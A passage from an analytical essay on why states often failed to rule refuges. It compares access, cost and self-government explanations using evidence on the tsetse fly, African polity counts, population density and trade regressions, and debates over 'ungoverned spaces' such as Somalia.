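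The two sets of figures may be easier to reconcile than they look. In the example above, the death rate settles at about 170 per 1,000, even though half of all newcomers die. A company that had kept forts on the coast for generations would have had many survivors on its staff, while an invading army would have had almost none. Öberg and Rönnbäck (2016), in *Mortality among European settlers in pre-colonial West Africa*, followed individual employees of the English Royal African Company between 1683 and 1766. They found that new arrivals were at the greatest risk and that the death rate rose with the total number of men on the coast, so a government that sent a larger force could expect to lose a larger share of it.

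### The tsetse fly

The tsetse fly lives only in Africa. It feeds on blood and spreads trypanosomes, parasites that cause sleeping sickness in people and nagana in livestock. Nagana is usually fatal to horses and cattle, but wild game carries the parasite without dying of it, so the disease persists even where no livestock are left.

Where nagana kills the large animals, people lose ploughs, carts and cavalry. Without manure, farmers have to leave their fields fallow for years or clear new ones, so the same land feeds fewer people. People also have to carry goods on their heads. A strong porter carries about 36 kilograms, so it takes 28 porters to move the load of one large wagon. Each day, those porters eat roughly three times as much as the wagon's horses and driver do when the horses can graze.

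Alsan (2015), in *The Effect of the TseTse Fly on African Development*, tested whether the fly also affected how African societies governed themselves. No reliable map shows where it lived before colonial rule, so Alsan built an index of where it could have lived. She used laboratory measurements of how temperature and humidity affect the fly's births and deaths to model its population, then applied the model to climate data for 1871 to calculate how many flies each ethnic group's homeland could support. She compared the index with anthropologists' records of several hundred African groups, controlling for temperature and humidity themselves, malaria, waterways, altitude and the quality of the land for farming.

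The estimates below show how a group's chance of having each feature changed when the index rose by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much places differ.

| Feature | Share of all groups | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Large domesticated animals | 63% | −23 |
| Intensive farming | 32% | −9 |
| Plough | 8% | −6 |
| Slavery | 85% | +10 |
| Political centralization | 33% | −7.5 |

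Population density also fell by about half. A group counted as politically centralized if it had at least two layers of authority above the local community, which leaves out petty chiefdoms.

Alsan tested whether the index was measuring something else about hot, damp places by calculating it for tropical regions outside Africa, where the climate would suit the fly but the fly is absent. There it had almost no relation to centralization, whereas in tropical Africa centralization was about 11 points lower for each one-standard-deviation rise in the index. When she slightly altered the temperatures in the formula, to represent a fly with different needs, the links with farming and politics disappeared.

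These checks are good evidence that the fly itself reduced the use of livestock. The result for centralization is weaker. It nearly vanished when Alsan used an index from other researchers' fieldwork, and it failed one of her two corrections for testing many outcomes at once. Even if the result holds, the fly explains only part of the difference in centralization between Africa and Eurasia. In a simulation with fewer flies, the share of centralized groups in tropical Africa rose from 30 to 43 per cent, compared with 63 per cent in Eurasia.

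The study is also indirect evidence about refuges, because it measures whether people in tsetse country built their own states, not whether outsiders tried to conquer them. Alsan quotes the historian Robin Law on one attempted conquest. The kingdom of Oyo, in what is now Nigeria, had cavalry that could overrun neighbouring Dahomey and beat any army that stood and fought. But the horses could not operate in the rainy season, presumably because of nagana, and the riders had trouble finding fodder. Oyo had to settle for brief raids and tribute, and Dahomey continued to govern itself.

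The tsetse fly also supports the view that states stayed out because conquest was not worth the cost. It kept the population thin, which reduced the taxes a conqueror could expect, and it killed pack animals, which made those taxes harder to collect. Alsan's figures cannot show whether a king who stayed out of tsetse country was unable to hold it or thought it too poor to bother with.

### When a barrier is only a high price

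A defender of the cost account can restate all of this in terms of money. The king could have bought more oxen, the governor could have asked for more recruits, and Oyo could have replaced its horses every year. On this view, states stayed out of some places because entering was too expensive, not because it was impossible.

It is fair to say a state chose to stay out of a refuge when more spending would have bought more control with the tools of the time. China, for example, paid what it took to feed its army in Tibet over some of the hardest routes in the world. The army entered in 1951, and within six months its advance force in Lhasa was close to starving. According to Scott, the government sent 3,000 tons of rice by ship to Calcutta and then by mule over the mountains. It also brought food from the north with 26,000 camels, more than half of which died or were injured.

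Rönnbäck, Öberg and Galli, in *Working in the 'White man's grave'*, found that the men who went to the small European forts in West Africa earned little extra pay for such a high risk of dying. They suggest that the recruits either cared little whether they survived or did not know how dangerous the coast was. Their employers could therefore staff the forts cheaply despite the high death rate.

European governments could also get round the barrier that fever posed to their armies, at least in part, by recruiting African soldiers, who were less likely to fall ill. Fevers killed 41 per cent of British soldiers in Sierra Leone each year between 1816 and 1837 but 0.2 per cent of African troops, according to Bioeconometrician's review of Curtin's book *Disease and Empire*. African kingdoms had ruled in the region for centuries with soldiers who had grown up there.

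But the restatement goes too far when extra money would have bought nothing. By the 1820s British doctors had largely given up cinchona bark, the one drug that worked against malaria. Curtin describes what they did instead. They drained 20 to 50 ounces of blood from a patient at the start of a fever, out of about 180 in the body, and gave large doses of a mercury compound. More doctors would probably have meant more deaths. The bark was available, but no minister in London weighed its price against the value of the interior, because nobody knew how much it could do. (Regular doses of quinine, which comes from the bark, became standard only in the late 1840s.)

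The claim that states stayed out because control was too expensive can never be wrong if every failure counts as proof of the expense. A better test is to ask what a state could have achieved with twice the budget, given what people knew at the time. If it would have gained much more control, it chose to stay out, but if the extra money would have led only to a few more kilometres or a few hundred more deaths, "could not" is more accurate. By this test, most states could have burned more hill villages than they did, but few could have governed the hills through the rainy season. Britain could have kept more forts on the West African coast in 1825, but it could not have occupied the interior with European troops.

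A state's ability to reach a refuge can change over a long struggle, as it did for the Qing against the Zunghars. Delalande (2013), in *Zomia, Land Without State*, objects that the states in Scott's account hardly develop over two thousand years, and asks whether they never learned from their failures. A ruler who expected to fight in the same hills every decade could build roads and storehouses or look for allies there.

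Terrain and disease did not usually defeat an army by themselves, either. France sent 59,000 soldiers against the slave revolt in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, between 1791 and 1803, and Bioeconometrician writes that yellow fever killed more than three-quarters of them. Even if that share is too high, it is hard to argue that France was unwilling to accept heavy losses. But the soldiers who survived the fever still had to fight the people of the colony, who had organised armies. In Burma, too, the rains trapped a garrison only if the people around it were hostile. The cliffs of Buhay did not keep the Spanish out, because the villagers sided with the Spanish.

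## The case that refuges were governed by their own people

Supporters of the self-government account argue that many refuges already had governments, with councils, courts and rules about who could hold power. An outside state, they say, had to break, replace or work through these institutions before it could rule. They therefore object to the access and cost accounts, which both start with a ruler who either cannot take land without a state or decides that it isn't worth taking.

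### Counting the governments of Africa

*Africa as a Success Story* (2025), by the economists Soeren Henn and James Robinson, provides the broadest recent evidence. They calculate that Africa had about 45,000 independent polities in 1880, shortly before European powers divided most of the continent. They count any community that answers to no higher authority as a polity, whether a village or an empire. At most 2 per cent were states. Henn and Robinson argue that African societies deliberately organised themselves to stop central power from emerging, and succeeded.

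Nobody counted polities in 1880, so the number is an estimate. An earlier draft, Henn and Robinson (2024), gives a figure of about 20,000 and explains the method in full. Henn and Robinson sorted Africa's ethnic groups by how many layers of authority each had above the local community. They estimated from historical population densities how many people lived under each type of organisation, then divided each total by the typical population of a polity of that type, which they took mostly from early anthropologists' reports. For states, they counted one polity per ethnic group.

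| Layers above the local community | Type of polity | Population in 1880 (millions) | Assumed people per polity | Number of polities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Village | 9.1 | 1,000 | 9,076 |
| One | Small chiefdom | 20.5 | 7,000 | 2,927 |
| Two | Larger chiefdom | 22.1 | 22,500 | 983 |
| Three | State | 21.5 | – | 45 |
| Four | Complex state | 3.8 | – | 4 |
| Unknown | Unknown | 33.5 | 6,000 | 5,589 |

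The result depends heavily on the assumed size of a village. Among the few village societies with usable data, the mean community size was 1,730 people and the median was 300. Henn and Robinson assumed 1,000. If the groups of unknown type followed the same pattern as the rest, their method would give about 49,000 polities with villages of 300 people and about 13,000 with villages of 1,730. Both 20,000 and 45,000 are therefore reasonable estimates, and states are a tiny share of either total.

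A count of polities also gives a village the same weight as a kingdom of half a million people. *Africa as a Success Story* (2026), the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the newer version, reports that roughly 44 per cent of Africans lived in state-like polities. The draft put the share living in states at around 20 per cent. A broader definition of a state may explain most of the gap, since adding the draft's larger chiefdoms to its states brings the share to 43 per cent.

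Most of the 45,000 polities were probably not refuges in the sense used here, because a refuge needs a stronger state nearby. A village surrounded only by similar villages stayed outside state rule because there was no state to rule it. The estimate is good evidence that tens of millions of people governed themselves without a state, but not that their institutions kept states out.

### How a society prevents kings

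Henn and Robinson's best example is the Tiv of Nigeria, who had no state institutions when Britain colonised them. The Tiv word *tsav* means power, especially the power to influence others. A person could have it naturally or acquire it through witchcraft, so anyone who became too influential came under suspicion. The anthropologist Paul Bohannan reported that witchcraft accusations "whittled down" men who had gained too much power.

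The Tiv also made it hard to turn wealth into power. Nobody could buy or sell land, and a man who asked for enough of it to grow a large surplus of yams was likely to be refused. People told Bohannan and his wife Laura that when someone has a great deal of money, "the compound spoils". People traded food and household goods in ordinary markets, but cattle, horses, brass rods and a special white cloth belonged to a separate sphere of prestige goods, so a successful yam farmer could not simply buy cattle with his profits. If he did acquire prestige goods, his neighbours respected him but also feared that he had *tsav*.

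The Igbo of south-eastern Nigeria, who had around 200 polities in 1880, relied more on formal checks. Each kinship group sent members to a governing council, and most villages had two halves that competed with and restrained each other. The Maasai of East Africa divided power by age. Men of similar age formed a set and moved through the grades of society together. The most senior elders held power only until they died and the next set replaced them.

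Some stateless societies accepted kings but limited their powers. Kinship groups in the eastern Congo invited the Alur, a more centralised people, to rule them and settle their disputes. The Alur kings had no claim to land, no right to tax and no monopoly of violence.

The hill people James C. Scott describes organised themselves to keep a neighbouring state away. The Tiv and the Igbo mainly guarded against rulers emerging among themselves, although the same arrangements could later hinder an outsider.

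It is harder to show that people designed the institutions for this purpose. The yam rule is fairly direct evidence, because the Tiv themselves said it was meant to prevent the damage that wealth would do. Age sets are weaker evidence, because they may have existed mainly to organise work, war or marriage and limited personal power only as a side effect. Much of the testimony also comes from anthropologists who worked under colonial rule, decades after 1880, and by then people may have described their old institutions as more egalitarian than they had been.

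Herbst attributes the lack of states to plentiful land and few people. Henn and Robinson disagree, citing statistical work that casts doubt on this explanation, including Osafo-Kwaako and Robinson's *Political Centralization in Pre-Colonial Africa* (2013). Their own map also gives some reason for doubt, because polities were packed most closely in south-eastern Nigeria and around Lake Victoria, neither of which was sparsely populated.

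### Conquest without a king to capture

A conqueror who defeats a king can make him sign a treaty, replace him with a cousin, or leave him in place and demand tribute. The king's officials already know who owes what. In a region of independent villages, a treaty with one village does not bind the next, and nobody has a list of taxpayers. The lack of a central ruler therefore raises the cost of control in the decision rule.

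In an invented example, two regions each have 200,000 people and would each yield 30,000 coins a year after collection costs. One is a kingdom and the other consists of 200 villages.

| | Kingdom | 200 villages |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns needed | 1 | 200 |
| Cost of each campaign | 50,000 | 500 |
| **Total cost of conquest** | **50,000** | **100,000** |
| Yearly tax after collection | 30,000 | 30,000 |
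| Yearly cost of keeping control | 2,000 | 40,000 |
| **Yearly result** | **+28,000** | **−10,000** |

In the kingdom, the 2,000 coins pay for an envoy and a guard at the king's court. In the villages, 20,000 coins pay for police posts, and another 20,000 pay for 40 repeat expeditions a year, because one village in five stops paying. Each village costs a hundredth as much to defeat as the kingdom, but the region as a whole is not worth governing.

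But conquering a divided region may cost less than this, because the conqueror can use some villages against others. If villages that have already submitted supply most of the soldiers, each campaign might cost 100 coins instead of 500. The total would then fall to 20,000 coins, less than half the cost of conquering the kingdom. The yearly loss stays the same unless those villages also agree to do the policing.

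Henn and Robinson concede that something like this happened, writing that the small polities "were easy to defeat militarily" and to play off against one another. Britain used the kingdom of Buganda to help conquer other groups in what is now Uganda, and let Buganda expand in return. The African states that resisted Europeans best could field large armies. Ethiopia defeated Italy at Adwa in 1896, and the Zulu kingdom defeated a British force at Isandlwana in 1879, though Britain conquered the Zulus later that year.

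Customs that helped small polities live side by side may have made this worse. In 92 of the 114 African languages that Henn and Robinson checked, the same word can mean both "guest" and "stranger". The only such language they found outside Africa was Hawaiian. They take this as a sign that African societies were used to absorbing newcomers and so did not at first see Europeans as a threat. A shared word is weak evidence of an attitude, but the Alur's subjects gave more direct testimony when they told an anthropologist that the Alur had come "slowly, slowly, like you British".

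For the African cases at least, the self-government account explains why societies were hard to govern more convincingly than why they were hard to conquer. A society without a king could lose every battle and still be expensive to administer, which is why colonial governments so often looked for chiefs to rule through.

### "Ungoverned spaces" after 2001

Al-Qaida had prepared the attacks of September 2001 from Afghanistan, and American policymakers worried that terrorists would find other sanctuaries where the state was weak. RAND (2007), an American research organisation, announced a study urging governments to treat such places as a distinct kind of security problem.

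*Ungoverned Territories*, a RAND study that Angel Rabasa and seven colleagues wrote for the US Air Force, defines an ungoverned territory as an area where a state "faces significant challenges in establishing control". The definition covers failed states, badly policed borders and neglected provinces of working states, and can include airspace, such as the routes that drug smugglers fly through Central America. The researchers examined eight regions, among them the Pakistani-Afghan border, the North Caucasus and the corridor of East African countries from Sudan to Mozambique.

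The researchers scored each region from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on two sets of indicators. "Ungovernability" covered how far the state had penetrated society, whether it had a monopoly on force, whether it controlled its borders and whether other states interfered. "Conduciveness" covered what a terrorist group would need: transport and banking, sources of income, a sympathetic population and a chance of going unnoticed. A region could be badly governed but unattractive to terrorists, for instance because it had no roads or banks.

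Rabasa and his colleagues granted that these places were not "devoid of governance", but said their structures of authority had no connection to the formal institutions of the state. Yet their index counted social and cultural resistance to the state as one sign of ungovernability. A community that settled its own disputes and turned officials away would have scored as more ungovernable even if its members lived in peace. Most of the recommendations aimed to extend the state's reach through better roads, development aid and stronger border controls.

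The study also sorts ungoverned territories by the reason for the state's absence. Its three types are close to the three explanations of refuges.

| RAND's type | Why the state is absent | Examples | Closest account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contested | Local forces dispute its control, to rule themselves or to profit from crime | Chechnya, Mindanao, Colombia | Self-government |
| Incomplete | It lacks the resources and competence to project its rule | Pakistani-Afghan border, Mexican-Guatemalan frontier | Access |
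| Abdicated | It believes that nothing cost-effective can be done, or feels little affinity with the local minority | Parts of the North Caucasus | Cost |

The North Caucasus is also listed under incomplete governance, and Chechnya, which is part of it, under contested governance. Even researchers who could interview officials and read current statistics did not trace the state's weakness there to a single cause. Historians working from a few Spanish letters or a passage of Strabo are unlikely to do better.

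Other definitions do not separate the reasons for a state's absence. One, quoted in Taylor's *Thoughts on the Nature and Consequences of Ungoverned Spaces* (2016), refers to places where the state is "unable or unwilling" to extend control and where no provincial, local or tribal government fully or effectively governs either. A refuge with a working council of its own would not count as ungoverned under that definition, although it could under RAND's.

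### The reply that such places have other governments

Clunan and Trinkunas, in *Ungoverned Spaces* (2010), challenge the concept of ungoverned space. Their case studies include clan rule in Pakistani Waziristan, long insurgencies in Colombia, and the internet. They argue that many kinds of authority govern such spaces, and that state-centred policies are unlikely to displace them. According to *Ungoverned Space, Fragile States, and Global Threats*, Clunan holds that people who call a place ungoverned are judging the type of government it has. Defense One (2015) published a similar argument for military readers, using the phrase "alternatively governed". The phrase does not imply that the alternative is good, since it was applied to communities under rebels such as Boko Haram.

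Writers on both sides discuss Somalia more than any other case. In *Governance without Government in Somalia* (2007), the political scientist Ken Menkhaus found that after the central government collapsed in 1991, communities built their own systems of security and law. Coalitions of businesspeople, traditional authorities and civic groups ran these systems, and some also provided social services. Menkhaus attributes part of the change to a shift "from warlord to landlord". A militia leader who has acquired property and businesses has more to lose from disorder, so he starts to want security, though not necessarily a state that would tax him.

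These governments stayed local, and they could not borrow from international lenders or issue passports that other countries would accept. Menkhaus also reports that foreign-backed attempts to revive a central government from the top down repeatedly failed and made little use of the local governments. He recommended a "mediated state", in which a small central government would leave most public tasks to local authorities and deal with communities through them.

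Al-Qaida tested how well this local order kept outsiders out when it sent people to Somalia in the early 1990s to find recruits and bases. *Al-Qa’ida’s (Mis)Adventures in the Horn of Africa*, a report by the Combating Terrorism Center at the US military academy at West Point, draws on 27 captured documents, most of them from 1992 to 1994. The newcomers met extortion, betrayal, high costs and clan conflicts they did not understand, although they had expected an easy haven. Few Somalis saw enough benefit in a foreign movement to risk losing their clan's support.

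The West Point researchers concluded that coastal Kenya suited al-Qaida better than Somalia. Kenya had working roads, a relatively stable society and ineffective police, and its sovereignty discouraged foreign armies from intervening. Menkhaus had earlier made much the same argument about weak states in general, and added that a foreigner is easier to notice where few foreigners live. One al-Qaida suspect, Suleiman Abdalla, lived in Mogadishu for more than four years and co-owned a hotel there before local, Kenyan and American forces seized him in 2003. According to one rumour, a sub-clan rival to his business partner's had kidnapped him; according to another, the partner had handed him over to get the whole hotel.

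The failure of al-Qaida's mission supports the self-government account, because al-Qaida was not a state and did not want to collect taxes, yet it met some of the same local obstacles as foreign governments and aid agencies. But al-Qaida also faced Western military strikes, and the documents record complaints about bad infrastructure, which fits the access account. And clan authority did not keep every armed movement out. Menkhaus (2012) reported in *Somalia's 20-Year Experiment in Hybrid Governance* that by 2012 the jihadist group al-Shabaab was one of the main powers in a country where the official government controlled little beyond the capital. Al-Shabaab had grown out of Somalia's own Islamist movements, which gave it local ties that al-Qaida's envoys had lacked.

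Somalia also shows that self-government offers little protection against punishment. Between August 1996 and January 1997, Ethiopian troops crossed the border and crushed an Islamist group that had bases around the town of Luuq. Somalia had no government to object or defend the border.

Somalia's statelessness also has a less flattering explanation. The *Somalia case study* on the British government's website describes political cartels that profit from foreign aid and prefer a state too weak to regulate them, and business allies who want predictable security but not taxes. If that is right, some of the resistance to a central government came from a wealthy few protecting their income, and ordinary Somalis may have wanted something else.

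American officials still describe some areas as ungoverned. In written testimony to the Senate in 2026, General Anderson, the head of US Africa Command, warned that Islamic State affiliates were exploiting "weak governance and ungoverned spaces" in the Sahel and the Lake Chad Basin. He wrote in the same passage that these groups want to establish a caliphate, which is a form of government. At a hearing that May, according to Africanews, Anderson complained that cuts to the American presence and the loss of regional allies had left an "intelligence black hole". He said the military could rush equipment to a crisis, but "you cannot surge trust". So even officials who call an area ungoverned depend on relationships with people who live there or nearby.

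Scholars have moved further from the idea that areas without a state are ungoverned. *Experiments in Liberation*, a 2025 conference paper, notes that research on "areas of limited statehood" has grown quickly, but objects that most of it concerns armed groups trying to copy or replace the state. One of the paper's cases is Somaliland, in the north of Somalia, where clans made a peace compact after the Somali state collapsed. Henn and Robinson trace that settlement to *heer*, a Somali tradition of contracts between families or clans for their common defence. The tradition helped people in Somaliland build their own state.

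### Why stronger states often did not try

Self-government explains why it was hard to impose rule on some places, but it does less to explain why powerful neighbours so often did not try. Appian's story of the nations that Rome turned away is especially hard to explain this way, because nothing about their political order was keeping Rome out.

A defender can answer that rulers learn from experience, as Spain did from its failed expeditions to the Igorot gold mines. This answer works only where rulers had made earlier attempts or had seen similar people resist someone else.

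Henn and Robinson argue that in Africa, the values that kept polities small also discouraged them from annexing one another. One historian of West Africa whom they cite found that victors did not normally take territory, and another writer suggested that a conqueror could not govern a city whose gods regarded him as a foreigner. A database of wars from 1400 to 1800 also lists far fewer conflicts in sub-Saharan Africa than in Europe or Asia, though Henn and Robinson admit that it covers societies without written records poorly. Herbst attributes the lack of annexation more simply to the abundance of land. In any case, shared African values could not have restrained Spain in Luzon or the Qing in Taiwan.

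The timing of the European conquest is a further difficulty. Africans had lived in small polities for centuries when European powers took most of the continent within a few decades after 1880. Councils and age sets had not suddenly stopped working, so the change must have come mainly from the European side, in what the invaders could do or wanted to do.

Defenders of the cost account might also count self-government as just another cost of control, like mountains or fever, and in a sense they would be right. They would still have to explain why a refuge cost so much to govern, and for places like Aritao, in its open plain, the explanation has more to do with the inhabitants than the land.

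## Whether population density predicts where states formed

In Jeffrey Herbst's version of the cost account, rulers built administrations only where enough people lived close together to pay for them. If so, dense areas should have more layers of authority than sparse ones, both within Africa and across the world. Researchers can check this prediction against many societies at once. Comparing Africa with Europe cannot settle the question, because the continents also differ in diseases, livestock and much else.

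Anthropologists had been arguing about this since 1940, when Meyer Fortes and E. E. Evans-Pritchard published *African Political Systems*, a collection of studies of eight African societies. Fortes and Evans-Pritchard denied that the densest societies were the ones with governments, and thought the opposite "equally likely". Stevenson (1968), in *Population and Political Systems in Tropical Africa*, sets out their figures. The Zulu, Ngwato and Bemba, who had central governments, had densities of between 1 and 1.5 people per square kilometre. The Nuer and the Logoli had no central government, and their densities were about 2.7 for the Nuer and about 150 for the Logoli.

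Stevenson wrote his book largely to refute Fortes and Evans-Pritchard. He argued that six societies were a poor sample, since all three states lay in the south-east of the continent and none was a major kingdom such as Buganda or Rwanda. The 1940 collection also had a chapter on Ankole, a Ugandan kingdom whose district had about 17 people per square kilometre in 1931, but Fortes and Evans-Pritchard left it out of the comparison. They had also used densities from the colonial period to judge states that formed before it. Stevenson argued that African states were generally denser than stateless societies, as elsewhere in the world, though he accepted that there were exceptions.

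Stevenson's hardest exception was the Igbo of south-eastern Nigeria. The palm oil trade had made parts of their region very crowded well before colonial rule, yet they had no state. Stevenson replied that earlier writers had played down the organisations that controlled Igbo markets and trade routes, and that the nature of the trade discouraged larger political units. The second point weakens his argument considerably, because it means that a dense population could do without a state if its economy worked in a certain way.

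According to Osafo-Kwaako and Robinson, Richard Vengroff's *Population Density and State Formation in Africa* (1976) supported Fortes and Evans-Pritchard's 1940 position, the political scientist Robert Bates sided with Stevenson in 1983, and Susan McIntosh returned to the 1940 position in 1999. None of them had systematically examined the most complete data available.

### A test on 186 societies

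Osafo-Kwaako and Robinson tested whether population density predicts where states formed in 2013, using the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample. George Murdock and Douglas White compiled this collection of 186 societies in 1969, choosing them to limit the number that shared a common origin. The forty in sub-Saharan Africa range from hunter-gatherers such as the Hadza to kingdoms such as Asante and Buganda.

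Political centralization in the sample ranges from 1, for a society with no authority above the local community, to 5, for a large state. Population density is divided into seven steps, from fewer than one person per 13 square kilometres to more than about 190 people per square kilometre.

Across the whole sample, societies with no authority above the community averaged 2.7 on the population density scale, and the others averaged 4.6. Within Africa, the less centralized half averaged 4.0 and the more centralized half 4.3, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

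Osafo-Kwaako and Robinson then used ordinary regression to estimate how much centralization rises, on average, with each step up in density. It rose by 0.386 of a level per step outside Africa, but by only 0.069 in Africa. A society three steps denser than another would score more than one level higher outside Africa, but only about a fifth of a level higher within it. If density had no relationship with centralization in Africa, an estimate at least as far from zero as 0.069 would still occur about half the time (p = 0.52). The results were similar when they controlled for latitude, longitude and disease, and when they used a second measure of centralization.

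Such a regression cannot show that density causes centralization, because a state may cause its population to grow. Osafo-Kwaako and Robinson therefore used an index of agricultural potential, which combines slope, soil and climate, because these affect density but rulers cannot easily change them. They first used the index to predict each society's density, then estimated how centralization varied with the predicted density. This method, called instrumental variables, isolates the effect of density only if good land affects centralization solely by supporting more people.

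The table shows both sets of estimates, in levels of centralization per step of density. The last column gives approximate 95 per cent ranges, calculated from the published figures.

| Method | Wider comparison | Sub-Saharan Africa | Range for Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.386 (outside Africa) | 0.069 | −0.14 to 0.28 |
| Ordinary regression, with controls | 0.363 (outside Africa) | 0.038 | −0.17 to 0.24 |
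| Instrumental variables | 0.461 (whole sample) | 0.337 | −0.24 to 0.91 |
| Instrumental variables, with controls | 0.590 (whole sample) | 0.503 | −0.38 to 1.39 |

Osafo-Kwaako and Robinson conclude that population density promotes centralization in the world as a whole but not in Africa. The ordinary regressions partly support this. The ranges estimated for Africa exclude a link as strong as the one elsewhere, but they include one more than half as strong, so a sample of 40 societies is too small to show that density made no difference there.

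The instrumental-variable estimates support the conclusion less well. The African estimates are about 73 and 85 per cent as large as those for the whole sample. They are not statistically significant only because they are imprecise, and they are compatible with density having the same effect in Africa as elsewhere. The instrument, agricultural potential, also predicts African densities poorly. Economists usually want a test statistic of at least 10 before they trust an instrument, and for Africa it was 5.4 without controls and 3.6 with them.

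Fertile land gives another reason to doubt the higher figures in the lower half of the table. It supports more people, but it also gives each family a larger surplus for a ruler to take. If that surplus helped states form, part of the effect that the method attributes to density comes from the surplus instead. Either explanation is consistent with the cost account, since density and surplus both raise revenue.

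Osafo-Kwaako and Robinson also rely on individual cases. The Igbo, the Tiv and the Kikuyu of Kenya lived in fertile, densely populated country without political centralization, while the Tswana had states in dry, thinly populated country. The Tswana are not among the 40 African societies on the map of the sample, so they are a separate example, though not a new one, because the Ngwato of the 1940 dispute were the largest Tswana state.

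The two economists suspect that social organisation explains more than population density does. Many stateless societies had secret societies, title societies and age sets like those of the Maasai. These cut across kinship groups, which made it hard for one family to dominate the rest. The economists cite a 1951 study by the anthropologist Paula Brown, which found that Asante had no such associations and that those in Dahomey and Nupe could not punish outsiders. All three had states. This fits the self-government account, though a king may also have suppressed or weakened associations that competed with him.

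### Trade as a better predictor

Bates also proposed that African states arose where trade was most profitable. Forest people could sell kola nuts to people in dry country and buy salt in return, but traders needed someone to keep the peace. He therefore expected to find states near the boundaries between ecological zones. Four of the eight societies he found beside such a boundary (50 per cent) had a central monarch, compared with eight of the twenty in uniform country (40 per cent). With so few societies, that difference proves very little.

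Fenske (2011), in *Ecology, trade and states in pre-colonial Africa*, repeated the comparison with 440 societies. He used a map of 17 types of vegetation to work out what share of each society's territory each type covered, and from these shares he calculated an index of ecological diversity:

**diversity = 1 − the sum of the squared shares**

A territory that is all forest scores 0 (1 − 1² = 0), and one that is half forest and half grassland scores 0.5 (1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5). The Luba of central Africa, who had a large kingdom, scored 0.69, while the Kela, who had no authority above the local community, scored 0.

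Fenske estimated that moving a society from ecologically uniform land to typically mixed land would raise its chance of having some authority above the local community by 11 to 13 percentage points. About 73 per cent of the societies had such an authority, so ecology explains only part of the variation. In a later talk, *On Origins of African States*, he gave the published article's estimate as 7 to 13 points. The article, Fenske (2014), reports that the link also holds when societies outside Africa are included.

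Fenske then added population density to his model. Density had almost no effect, and the estimate for diversity barely changed. On the model's underlying scale of centralization, a society one standard deviation denser than another scored about 0.03 higher, whereas going from uniform to mixed country added about 0.34. But he had to use densities from 1960 in place of earlier ones, and by then colonial rule had moved many people around. Stevenson had criticised Fortes and Evans-Pritchard for much the same thing.

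If Fenske is right, Herbst's emphasis on density was probably mistaken, but the cost account could still be correct, because a ruler can tax caravans at a few markets or river crossings without sending officials to every village. The king of Oyo depended heavily on taxes on trade, and the kings of Toro, in Uganda, personally owned the salt trade from Lake Katwe. In the invented sparse district described earlier, a busy trade route could have turned the yearly loss into a gain, as the mine did.

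A strong state might, however, have conquered a good trading area instead of growing up in one. Toro, for example, seized the district around Lake Katwe soon after it became independent. Large territories also contain more kinds of country simply because they are large, so Fenske divided Africa into squares one degree wide and found the same link. This did not rule out conquest, so he also examined the histories of six states that strongly influenced his results. Toro and the Luba had captured trading regions after growing strong, but the other four had not. Only the Luba clearly rose and fell with trade.

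Fenske also tried to isolate the effect of ecology with an instrument, as Osafo-Kwaako and Robinson did for density. The 2011 version used the variation in temperature across a society's territory. Without controls the estimate was positive and significant, but with the full set it was 1.0 with a standard error of 2.7, too imprecise to be useful. The published version instead used the difference in rainfall between the wettest and driest parts of the territory, and he reports that his result held up.

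Trade, like population density, fails to predict where states formed in some individual cases. Osafo-Kwaako and Robinson point out that the Igbo traded intensely without forming a state, while Buganda became a state without much external trade.

### States that create their own populations

A positive link between density and states could also arise because states made their populations grow. Osafo-Kwaako and Robinson describe two peoples who lived across the Kasai River from each other, in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The Bushong were the dominant group in the Kuba kingdom, while the Lele lived in independent villages. The two peoples had similar languages, houses and crafts and believed they had a common origin, but in the twentieth century the anthropologist Mary Douglas found that the Bushong were much richer.

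The historian Jan Vansina traced the difference to King Shyaam, who probably founded the Kuba state in the 1620s. Kuba farmers switched to higher-yielding American crops and began to harvest maize two or three times a year, while the Lele still harvested it once. Kuba men began to marry before twenty, and because men did not farm until they married, earlier marriage meant that many more of them farmed. Output per person roughly doubled. Osafo-Kwaako and Robinson think the population almost certainly grew too, though they give no figures.

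The Kuba state in the Kasai seems to have formed before the land became productive and well populated, though a researcher who visited in 1850 might have concluded that those conditions had produced the state. Rwanda's kings similarly created a state in the seventeenth century and consolidated it in the eighteenth, before the population expanded in the nineteenth. The archaeologist Charles Stanish has reported the same sequence in Latin America.

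Rulers also moved people. Herbst describes African kings marching captives home, which made their own territory denser and the raided country emptier. Low density in a refuge may therefore be the result of a predatory state nearby rather than the reason the state stayed away.

If states usually increased their own populations, though, African states should also be denser than their stateless neighbours, but the ordinary regressions show little sign of this. The slave trade or disease may have offset the growth. Osafo-Kwaako and Robinson suggest that crowded places may have had more disease, which could have weakened states there and hidden a real benefit of density. The Kuba and Rwanda may instead be unusual cases. Data on forty societies, with density recorded in seven coarse steps, are not enough to choose between these explanations.

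A partial remedy is to use density estimates from long before the states existed. *A Precolonial Paradox?* (Wilfahrt 2025), which studies how nineteenth-century African states affect conflict and wealth today, controls for estimated population density in the first century. Later figures might reflect the population that medieval empires such as Ghana and Songhai had built up. But estimates for so early a date are necessarily rough.

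### Sparse colonies that became strong states

James Robinson raised a different objection to Herbst in 2002, in a review essay on *States and Power in Africa*. He pointed out that among the countries Europeans colonised, the thinly populated ones became the strongest states. Australia, which Chege also cited against Herbst, fits this pattern, as do Canada and the United States. Robinson put more weight on the slave trade and colonial rule, which he thought had damaged African institutions.

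Herbst's defenders can reply that settlers supplied the motive to build a state that was missing elsewhere, as they did in Southern Rhodesia. In Canada and Australia, settlers wanted courts, police and land registries to protect what they had taken. Low density may even have attracted them, because they saw existing inhabitants as rivals for farmland, whereas a king who lived on taxes would have seen each additional inhabitant as a source of revenue.

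This reply is plausible, but accepting it means abandoning the prediction that sparsely populated places will have weak states. Density alone can't predict whether outsiders will want to control a place, because that depends on whether they want its people or its land. It also means that a thin population protected a refuge only from rulers who wanted subjects. Settlers were more likely to see thinly populated country as an opportunity, and the peoples who lived there generally lost their land.

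### Where states arose and where they stopped

Osafo-Kwaako and Robinson, like Fenske, study how many layers of authority a society had of its own. But whether a refuge survived depends on what a nearby state did about it. The Lele would score 1 for centralization and the Kuba kingdom would score higher, but neither score helps to explain why Kuba kings did not rule the Lele villages across the river. The Lele would have scored the same even if the nearest kingdom had been a thousand kilometres away.

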